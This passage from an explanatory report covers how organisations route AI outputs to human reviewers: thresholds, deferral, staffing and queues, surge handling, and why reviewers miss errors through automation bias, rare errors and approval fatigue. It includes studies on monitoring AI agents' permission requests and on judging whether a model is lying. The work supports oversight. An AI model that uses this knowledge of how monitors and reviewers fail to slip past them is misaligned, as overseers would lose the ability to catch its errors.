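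Severe categories need many more labelled answers. Salem and colleagues set the same limit for every group, but the insurer would want a limit of 0.5% for medication. With four categories and the Bonferroni correction, the threshold would have to release at least 875 labelled answers, all of them right, before the insurer could rely on it. Until then, the insurer would have to handle medication answers as it does in the top fixed tier.

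The thresholds also go out of date when the system changes. After the researchers switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for reasoning, the outputs that passed the old threshold had an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Random mistakes in the labels had a safer effect. When the researchers changed 5% of the labels at random, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, but the error rate stayed within the limit. Most of the changed labels belonged to correct answers, so the model looked worse than it was. Auditors who tend to overlook errors would make the model look better than it is, and the threshold would be too loose.

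### Learned deferral

Learned deferral takes into account whether a person would do better than the AI, which a threshold on the AI's confidence does not. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described the idea in 2018, training a model to pass cases to a human decision-maker while allowing for that person's mistakes. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated deferral as an extra label the model could choose, and gave a training method whose learned rule approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows.

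Let *m* be the probability that the AI is right about a case and *h* the probability that a person would be right. If the person's decision replaces the AI's and their time costs *c*, deferring is worthwhile when

(*h* − *m*) × *S* > *c*.

The model can use the category as one of its inputs when estimating *h* and *m*. Suppose the assistant is right on 96% of medication questions and a pharmacist on 99%. Sending a typical medication question to the pharmacist averts 6 units of harm, before subtracting the cost of the pharmacist's time. If the assistant is right on 98% of billing questions and staff on 97%, sending a typical billing question to staff does harm, though it may still make sense to send those on which the assistant is unusually weak.

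The training data are hard to collect because each case needs the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. An organisation can't rely on its records of past escalations, which mostly contain cases where the AI had low confidence. It also has to collect new data when it changes its model or its reviewers.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much routing questions between people and an AI could improve accuracy on safety tasks, such as judging whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer from each group of three people. These groups were right on 62.5% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a perfect router would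 have been right on 78.0%.

The real routers fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing policy that did best on each combination's test questions, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources on its own.

### Routing before an answer exists

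A rule based on the question can be applied before the AI answers. The insurer could send a question about a drug directly to a pharmacist, who would then not be influenced by the assistant's answer. But the pharmacist would have to write an answer instead of checking one, and the rule couldn't use warning signs in the assistant's answer.

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decided whether to answer it itself or leave it to people. It followed written rules, based on an earlier study, that amounted to an expert's list of categories. The rules assigned most questions to the AI by default and gave people those involving facts they could look up, social manipulation, everyday fraud, cultural judgement and slow mechanical tasks such as counting characters.

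On average, the router was about one percentage point less accurate than the AI alone and three points more accurate than people alone. With only eight datasets, neither difference was statistically significant. The router was 15 points less accurate than perfect routing.

The averages don't show the router's large mistakes in particular categories. On questions about different cultures, the router was nearly 7 points less accurate than the AI and within a point of people's accuracy, presumably because the rules sent nearly all of these questions to people. On questions about whether a model was lying, the router was about 5 points more accurate than the AI but 6 to 7 points less accurate than people, so sending all of these questions to people would have worked better. As in Lai and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments, rules that had seemed sensible for one set of data failed on another.

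The second router learned from results instead of following written rules. It used the internal state of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, after that model had read a question but before it answered. Shi and colleagues trained the router on 794 questions to predict how much more accurate a person would be than the model.

This router was more accurate than both people and the model on two of the eight datasets. On four others, its accuracy was the same as people's, as it would be if it had sent them every question. Weighted by the number of questions, its overall accuracy comes to 65.0%, compared with 52.6% for the model, 64.6% for people and 75.1% for perfect routing. Giving each dataset to either people or the model, whichever was more accurate on it, would have scored 64.9%. This simple rule has a slight advantage because it relies on hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the learned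 router had found little beyond differences between categories.

### Ranking by review value

The most refined rule ranks all outputs by how much good a review would do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, calculate this as

review value = risk of error × repairability × severity / cost of review.

This is the value-of-review rule from earlier, with repairability in place of the catch rate. Park and colleagues define repairability as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is high if the available evidence contains what a reviewer needs to correct the error, and the second is high if there is only one clear way to correct it. A wrong number copied from a table scores 1 on both. A claim that applies a finding too broadly scores 0.3 on both, for a product of 0.09, because the evidence may show that the claim is too broad without showing how to reword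 it.

To test the idea, they built a set of 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were right, and half contained deliberate errors of five types. The review budget covered 20% of the set, or 144 answers. One method ranked answers only by risk of error, and the other ranked them by estimated review value. The two methods sent almost the same number of wrong answers to review, both close to the maximum of 144.

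They chose different errors, however. The evidence could correct about 43 of the errors that the risk ranking selected, compared with about 102 for the review-value ranking. As a result, the risk ranking left 0.881 of all wrong answers uncorrected, while the review-value ranking left 0.716. The review-value ranking also did better at budgets of 5%, 10% and 40%.

No people reviewed the answers. A fixed rule determined which errors were correctable, mostly by type. The review-value method's ranking used error type too, so the experiment favoured that method. Its advantage also depends on reasonable estimates of repairability. When Park and colleagues randomly changed the two numbers behind those estimates by up to 0.1, the method won every time, but with changes of up to 0.3 it won 84.3% of the time.

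More seriously, the method left more severe errors unreviewed than the risk ranking did. When wrong answers are weighted by severity, its unreviewed share was 0.119 higher. In one run, it selected for review nearly all of the wrong numbers, which had the lowest severity, and none of the overly broad claims, which had twice that severity. The severe errors were often the hardest to correct.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what reviewers can do. If they can only correct answers, reviewing an error they can't correct wastes their time. But a pharmacist who can't work out the right dose can still withhold the answer and tell the customer to ask a doctor. The insurer should therefore use the probability that a reviewer prevents the harm by any means, which may be much higher than the probability that the reviewer corrects the answer.

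Measured this way, the catch rate would have to differ greatly between categories to change the insurer's priorities. Even if reviewers prevented 90% of the harm from coverage errors, it would still be better to check a random medication answer as long as reviewers prevented more than about 11% of the harm from medication errors. Differences in catch rate are more likely to matter within a category. A reviewer can quickly compare a stated co-payment with the customer's plan, but may need much longer to judge whether the plan would pay for an unusual treatment, and may still get it wrong.

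The formula gives the best order only if the probabilities are calibrated, severity and repairability are on meaningful scales, and total harm is the sum of the individual harms. When reviews take different amounts of time, ranking by value per minute is an approximation, because a long review may not fit into the remaining time. The insurer would have to estimate all of these quantities for each answer, and in the earlier example the gain over the mixed rule was less than 1%.

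## Matching the number of reviews to the staff

A routing rule can select more answers than reviewers have time to read. The insurer must then hire more reviewers or leave some answers unread. To choose, it needs to know how much harm one more review would prevent.

### The price of one more review

In economic terms, the shadow price of a review is the harm that reviewers could have averted by spending the same time on the unread answer most worth checking. If the insurer works through its categories in order of context risk and picks answers at random within each, the shadow price falls in steps.

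| Reviews already made per week | Category of the next answer | Harm averted by the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,000 | Medication | 4% × 200 × 70% = 5.6 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | Insurance coverage | 5% × 20 × 70% = 0.7 |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Billing | 2% × 5 × 70% = 0.07 |
| More than 30,000 | Opening hours and forms | 0.5% × 1 × 70% = 0.0035 |

At 4,000 reviews a week, staff can check every medication answer, so the next review goes to a coverage answer and averts 0.7 units. The average review averts 3.15 units, over four times as much. An insurer that based hiring decisions on the average would take on too many reviewers.

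If a review costs the equivalent of 0.7 units, as in the earlier example, checking another coverage answer at random only breaks even. If the insurer chooses coverage answers by score instead, the next one in line has about a 6.3% chance of being wrong, so checking it averts about 0.9 units. The insurer could check roughly 640 more answers a week before that chance fell to 5%, below which a review costs more than it averts.

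A second review has to meet the same threshold as a first. After one review, 1.2% of medication answers are still wrong, so a second reviewer who caught 70% of those errors would avert 1.68 units per answer, more than a random coverage check does. But the second reviewer may well miss the same errors as the first, and would have to catch at least 29% of the remaining errors to do better than a coverage check.

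### How many reviewers, and how busy

Medication and coverage answers probably take longer to check than the average answer. At six minutes each, 4,000 reviews take 400 hours. If a reviewer has 30 productive hours a week after meetings, training and breaks, and the insurer wants reviewers to be busy for 85% of that time, each does 25.5 hours of reviewing. The insurer therefore needs 15.7 reviewers, or 16 in practice. A seventeenth would add 255 reviews a week and prevent about 179 units of harm.

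The spare time keeps customers from waiting long. Suppose a single reviewer takes *s* minutes per answer on average and is busy for a share *ρ* of the time. Answers arrive at random, and review times vary so much that a half-finished review has as long left, on average, as a new one. A new answer then waits about *s* minutes for each answer already in the system. If the average wait is *W*, each answer spends *W* + *s* minutes there, and since answers arrive at a rate of *ρ*/*s* per minute, the system contains (*W* + *s*)*ρ*/*s* of them on average. Therefore *W* = *ρ*(*W* + *s*), which gives

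*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

The wait depends on the spare capacity, 1 − *ρ*. Raising occupancy from 95% to 99% adds only 4% more work but cuts the spare capacity to a fifth, so the wait grows about fivefold. Answers wait much less when reviewers share one queue, because each answer can go to whoever is free first. The last column of the table uses Erlang C, the corresponding formula for several reviewers.

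| Occupancy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, 16 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 30 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| 99% | 594 minutes | 36 minutes |

Specialisation reduces the benefit of sharing. If only eight pharmacists can check medication answers and the other eight reviewers take coverage answers, the average wait at 83% occupancy rises from 0.9 to 2.4 minutes. Reviewers working near full occupancy would also tire and probably miss more errors.

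Facebook built a simulator, QUEST, because its review system did not meet the assumptions behind such formulas. Workloads changed over time and could exceed capacity, and nobody knew how severe a post was until someone had reviewed it (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *QUEST*). The simulator replays past posts along with reviewers' schedules and skills, so managers can test a change before making it. In one example, moving a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas raised their occupancy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. The single-reviewer formula would predict roughly a ninefold increase in waiting, so it is about right even for this system.

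Managers can also simulate a sudden batch of posts, such as 200 hours' worth, to see how it would affect the queues. Makhijani and colleagues prefer simulation to live experiments partly because reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one affects the others.

### When a whole category arrives at once

The formulas assume that answers arrive independently, in which case the weekly number of medication questions would typically vary by only about 45 around the average of 2,000. But questions in a category often have a common cause. A drug recall or a new product can prompt thousands of people to ask about the same thing, and a category rule sends all of those answers to a reviewer.

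Suppose a recall doubles the number of medication questions for a week. Reviews then take 600 hours, but the 16 reviewers have only 480, so 1,200 answers are still waiting at the end of the week. Even if demand returns to normal at once, reviewers have only 80 spare hours a week and need a week and a half to catch up. The insurer could avoid the backlog by dropping its 2,000 coverage checks during the recall. If it normally picks the answers for those checks at random, dropping the checks allows 1,400 more units of harm.

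A fixed confidence threshold can cause a surge in reviews if the recall leads people to ask questions that the assistant is unsure about. Always sending the 4,000 lowest-scoring answers to review avoids this.

San Francisco had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The cars did not ask at every dark signal, so this was only partly a category rule, but the power cut still caused many requests to arrive together.

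According to a filing to the state regulator, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, which stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. One of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide as of March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

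### Letting the queue set the threshold

One response to surges is to make the routing rule depend on how many cases are waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform that decides, when a post arrives, whether to keep or remove it and whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the platform also decides which waiting post that person should check.

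The platform can observe a post's type, meaning features such as its format or topic, but only a reviewer can tell whether the post is harmful. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody looks at it. A wrong decision about a post does harm until the post is reviewed, or for its whole lifetime if the platform never sends it to review. However, each post sent to review makes other posts wait longer.

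A fixed rule can send reviewers too many posts or too few. In an example that Lykouris and Weng analyse, one post arrives every period and reviewers can finish one every two periods on average. If the platform sends every post to review, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. If it sends none, the reviewers have nothing to do, and a fixed threshold can have the same result if every post that arrives is of a type it excludes.

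Their rule, called BACID, admits a post to the queue if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the expected loss per period from relying on the AI's decision, *ℓ* is the post's lifetime, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant *β* is 1/√(*K* × the longest lifetime), where *K* is the number of types. With two types and lifetimes of 400 periods, *β* is about 0.035. A new post with an expected loss of 0.2 per period is then sent for review if no more than two posts of its type are waiting, and one with an expected loss of 0.05 is sent only if none are waiting. The next free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review each type.

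Lykouris and Weng compare each rule with an ideal plan that knows in advance how many posts and reviewers to expect. In the worst case, the extra loss per period from sending everything or nothing to review grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. Under BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts last four times as long, the limit on the extra loss doubles. They also prove that no fixed, deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth.

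In a simulation, the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the backlog did much worse. One of the five adjusted admissions to the known staffing level in each period, so knowing the staff schedule did not make up for ignoring the backlog.

A busy queue can also prevent a platform from learning about a category. In another example, 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform doesn't know this at first. Text posts always have the longer queue, so nobody reviews a video, and the platform never discovers the problem and keeps them all. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve a priority slot for one post at a time whose type the platform still knows too little about. The insurer's minimum audit sample has the same purpose, so the insurer should keep it during a surge.

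The guarantee assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the platform knows how long each post will matter. The model also concerns posts that may stay visible while they await review. A medication answer does no harm while it is held for review, though the customer has to wait for it. The insurer could reasonably base the number of coverage answers people check on the length of the queue, but still have a person check every medication answer before release.

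### Assigning cases to particular reviewers

Reviewers have different strengths, and the best one can't take every case. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about a first case and a 90% chance on a second, while Ben has a 94% chance on the first and 60% on the second. Each has time for one case. If the first case goes to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If Ben takes the first case and Ana the second, it is 1.84.

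*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that assigns a whole batch of cases together. One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision would be right, and another estimates the same for each reviewer. Both models give more weight to more serious errors. A solver then searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions within each person's workload limit. The method needs only one reviewer's past decision per case, so its training data is much easier to collect than data with every reviewer's opinion on every case.

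DeCCaF was tested on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. In five of six scenarios it clearly beat a method that gave each case in turn to the most suitable analyst with time left. In the sixth it did no better than random assignment. Real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones, whose errors follow a formula.

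The method may also make the best reviewers look worse than they are by giving them the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some random cases so that managers can compare people fairly and update the estimates.

### Reviewing part of a case

Staff can also cover more cases by checking only part of each one. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI model scores all ten, a person scores a few, and a statistical model combines their scores to predict the average score that reviewers gave the paper.

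Asking a person about an aspect is more useful the more human judgements vary in ways the AI's scores don't explain, and the better that variation predicts the final score. A large disagreement between people and the AI isn't enough to make asking useful. If the AI always rates clarity two points too high, the statistical model can subtract two points without a human rating.

On 3,408 conference papers, human judgements on all ten aspects predicted the final score with an average error of 0.481 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5-mini's scores plus human judgements on three aspects had an error of 0.475, compared with about 0.70 for GPT-5-mini's scores alone. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement worked considerably worse. When humans judged three aspects, the best rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three did just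 as well.

No reviewers took part in the experiment; a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews. Those reviews also supplied the scores to be predicted, so the results are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer still has to read the paper. The rule never chose ethics for human review, and fewer than 4% of the old reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects and that a random share of cases get a full review.

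For the insurer, a partial check is worthwhile if it cuts review time by a larger proportion than it cuts the catch rate. Suppose reviewers check only the amounts in a coverage answer, which takes four minutes instead of six and lowers the catch rate from 70% to 60%. In 200 hours they could check 3,000 random answers instead of 2,000 and avert 1,800 units instead of 1,400. The full check would be better if the partial one took more than about five minutes.

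### What to do with the overflow

Some outputs will arrive when the review queue is full, however well an organisation plans. The costs below are for one medication answer.

| Overflow rule | What the customer gets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A checked answer, late | 2.4 units from errors the reviewer misses, plus the delay and the price of the review |
| Refuse | A referral elsewhere | The harm of having no answer |
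| Release with a label | An immediate answer marked as unchecked | 8 units, or 6 if the label prevents a quarter of the harm |
| Switch the feature off | No answers in this category | The harm of having no answer, for every question |

If reviewers could otherwise check a random coverage answer, reviewing a held answer means giving up a check that would prevent 0.7 units of harm on average. Holding a medication answer is then better than releasing it unread as long as the delay does less than 4.9 units of harm. Holding a coverage answer gains nothing even if the delay is harmless, so the insurer should release it. If medication answers alone exceed the reviewers' capacity, reviewing a held one means giving up 5.6 units of harm prevention, because it displaces the review of another medication answer. Holding therefore helps during a short surge but not during a permanent shortage of staff.

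Refusing to answer a medication question is better than releasing an unread answer if going without an answer does less than 8 units of harm. Refusing works best when customers can easily reach a pharmacist, though referring them to the insurer's own telephone line may just move the queue there. A label is easier to provide but only helps if customers act on it, which the insurer would have to test. Releasing unread answers is especially risky if developers trained the system to leave hard cases to people. Alves and colleagues advise against such training partly because the system would do worst on those cases when reviewers were unavailable.

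Holding an action for review is safe only if the system can wait without causing harm. Waymo's cars waited in the street, where they blocked traffic and sometimes each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, so a queue that treats each request separately may be slow to clear. Incidents also continued after Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., and SFMTA recorded the most between 6 and 8 p.m.

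Waymo has since relaxed the rule. During a regional power cut, the company can now tell its cars that they need not ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Thousands of successful crossings support this change, but a dark junction in a gridlocked city may be more dangerous than an isolated one. An organisation that plans to drop a review rule in a crisis should first measure the error rate under those conditions, or at least simulate them.

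The insurer can also decide in advance the order in which it will respond to a surge. It would first drop coverage checks, which frees enough time for about 4,000 medication answers a week at 85% occupancy. If the volume exceeded that, it would hold medication answers for a few hours at most, then refer customers to a pharmacist. It would switch the feature off if the backlog kept growing or if audits found that the event behind the surge had made the answers less reliable.

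## How well reviewers catch errors

The insurer's figures assume that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong answers they see. Reviewers may catch far fewer because they trust the AI too much, see errors so rarely that they stop expecting them, or are tired. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

### Automation bias

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers give experts wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

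| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Right suggestions may have raised accuracy in the first column, and readers would have got some of the cases in the second wrong without any advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

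People also miss things that an AI fails to mention. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed they spent less time looking at suspicious areas in those cases. An answer that leaves out a drug interaction could mislead the insurer's pharmacists in the same way, because nothing in the text prompts them to look for one.

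Other experiments report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice from the AI led them to change a correct estimate to an incorrect one. Overall, they did better with the AI than without it. A time limit didn't make these changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

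The largest experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler task in which 2,784 crowdworkers checked suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants randomly assigned to supply the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance best, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

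### Why the experiments disagree

The radiologists' 54.5% and the pathologists' 7% differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that radiologists gave after a wrong suggestion, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct judgements that pathologists reversed because of the AI.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as the more experienced radiologists did. But experts also make more correct judgements that the AI can lead them to change. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis of older software that marked possible cancers on mammograms. The software increased the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and reduced it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

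Training and high stakes may make people more careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. They had studied AI and could also expect to use such systems in combat, so the study can't show whether training or the stakes made the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

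The AI's accuracy also affects how well reviewers catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If an insurer upgrades its assistant, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

These factors do not explain every difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites studies that gave domain experts the same kind of role, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, but reached different conclusions about whether automation bias occurred. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the rate measured in someone else's experiment.

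### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no AI misleads them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Professionals show the same effect in their ordinary work. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

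Carelessness need not be the cause. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each answer looks, and that these impressions follow bell curves of equal spread, with wrong answers on average two standard deviations more suspicious than right ones. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should mark an answer as wrong if it is more suspicious than the average right answer by at least

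1 + ½ × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

standard deviations, where *p* is the share of answers that are wrong. If half of them are wrong, the bar is at 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of the errors. If 4.5% are wrong, the bar rises to about 2.5 and the reviewer catches only 30%, despite being just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues supported this explanation: rare targets changed how much evidence people required, not how well they could see.

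This reviewer treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which makes no sense for medication answers. To bring the bar back to 1, the reviewer would have to treat a missed error as about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer would then flag 16% of the right answers as errors.

Reviewers who expect few errors may also spend less time looking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm done by an error that gets through. If the AI's error rate *q* is below some threshold *q*₀, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the worker checks just enough that errors get through at the rate *q*₀, however often the AI is wrong. The share of errors caught is then 1 − *q*₀/*q*, which falls as the AI improves.

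Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects AI reviewers checking drafts containing nine figures from company filings. Reviewers told a rate ten times too low checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when they were told the true rate. People may not respond as sharply, but the result is a reason to tell reviewers how often the outputs in their queue are wrong.

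### Fatigue and approval fatigue

AI agents that ask permission for each action can produce hundreds of requests in a session. People who face too many may start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read such requests carefully.

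A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To measure what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

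Fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. It probably mattered that they had no codebase of their own to lose and that each saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who approved fastest. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default, but even a large bias would leave the catch rate well below 70%.

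The testers' decisions added little to the classifier's. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused six. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is a rule based on category.

Too many requests can also lead people to switch review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions to go ahead without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

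*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of each request.

### How far the catch rate can fall

The routing rule determines how many errors reviewers see, so it can affect how well they review. The table compares three of the insurer's rules, each filling a queue of 4,000 answers. The last column gives the catch rate reviewers would need under each rule to avert as much harm as they do under the score rule with a 70% catch rate.

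| Rule | Share of the queue that is wrong | Harm in the queue | Harm averted at a 70% catch rate | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores overall | 6.2% | 5,270 | 3,689 | 70% |
| Category rule | 4.5% | 18,000 | 12,600 | 20.5% |
| Category and score combined | 8.0% | 20,800 | 14,560 | 17.7% |

The score rule gives reviewers more errors to find than the category rule, and reviewers may also trust the assistant less if they know that every answer in the queue had low confidence. The category queue includes many confident, correct answers. Low error prevalence and automation bias could therefore both make reviewers less effective under the category rule.

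Reviewers would have to become much less effective under the category rule before the score rule averted more harm. At a catch rate of 21%, the category rule would still avert slightly more harm than the score rule does at 70%. If review got worse only for medication answers, the catch rate for those answers could fall to about 14% before the two rules averted equal harm.

The difference in prevalence alone is unlikely to have so large an effect. In Lijo's model, reviewers who catch 70% of errors in the score queue would catch about 59% in the category queue and avert roughly 10,600 units of harm. The reviewer who minimises mistakes would catch 36% in the score queue and 30% in the category queue. With that reviewer, the category rule would avert 5,400 units of harm and the score rule about 1,900.

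But Anthropic's testers had a catch rate below break-even. If the insurer's pharmacists approved answers as readily as the testers approved commands, while staff working from the score queue stayed alert, the category rule would lose its advantage. A pharmacist who spends six minutes on an answer may catch more errors than a tester clicking through requests, but the insurer needs to measure the catch rate in each queue to be sure.

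Adding a score raises the share of reviewed answers that are wrong to 8%. Among the selected coverage answers, the share rises from 5% to 12%. Reviewers still check every medication answer, so 4% of those are wrong under either rule, and pharmacists with their own queue of medication answers would see no more errors than before.

### When more escalation makes review worse

If extra work tires reviewers, sending them more outputs can reduce the number of errors they catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for a coding agent, using 125 possible actions, 83 of which Turan judged to need approval or blocking. A language model, with some fixed rules, gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a reviewer.

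The simulated reviewer makes no errors in the first *C* reviews. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
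| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every simulated case, escalating all the actions is worse than escalating about two thirds of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, so the simulation cannot show how much review is too much. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, and about two thirds of the actions need attention, far more than in ordinary use.

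Even a much smaller decline from fatigue can cancel the benefit of adding safer answers to the queue, because the most dangerous ones are already there. Suppose the insurer asks the same reviewers to check 400 more random coverage answers a week, an increase of 10%. The harm in the queue rises from 18,000 units to 18,400. If the extra work lowers the catch rate from 70% to below about 68.5%, reviewers avert less harm than before.

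### Remedies

Planting errors is the remedy with the best evidence for reviewers' tendency to miss errors when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reported that several attempts to make observers less willing to dismiss rare targets failed, but that short periods with common targets and immediate feedback worked. The improvement lasted when targets became rare again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar proposal for workplaces, "reliance drills" that test whether employees rely too much on AI, but gives no results.

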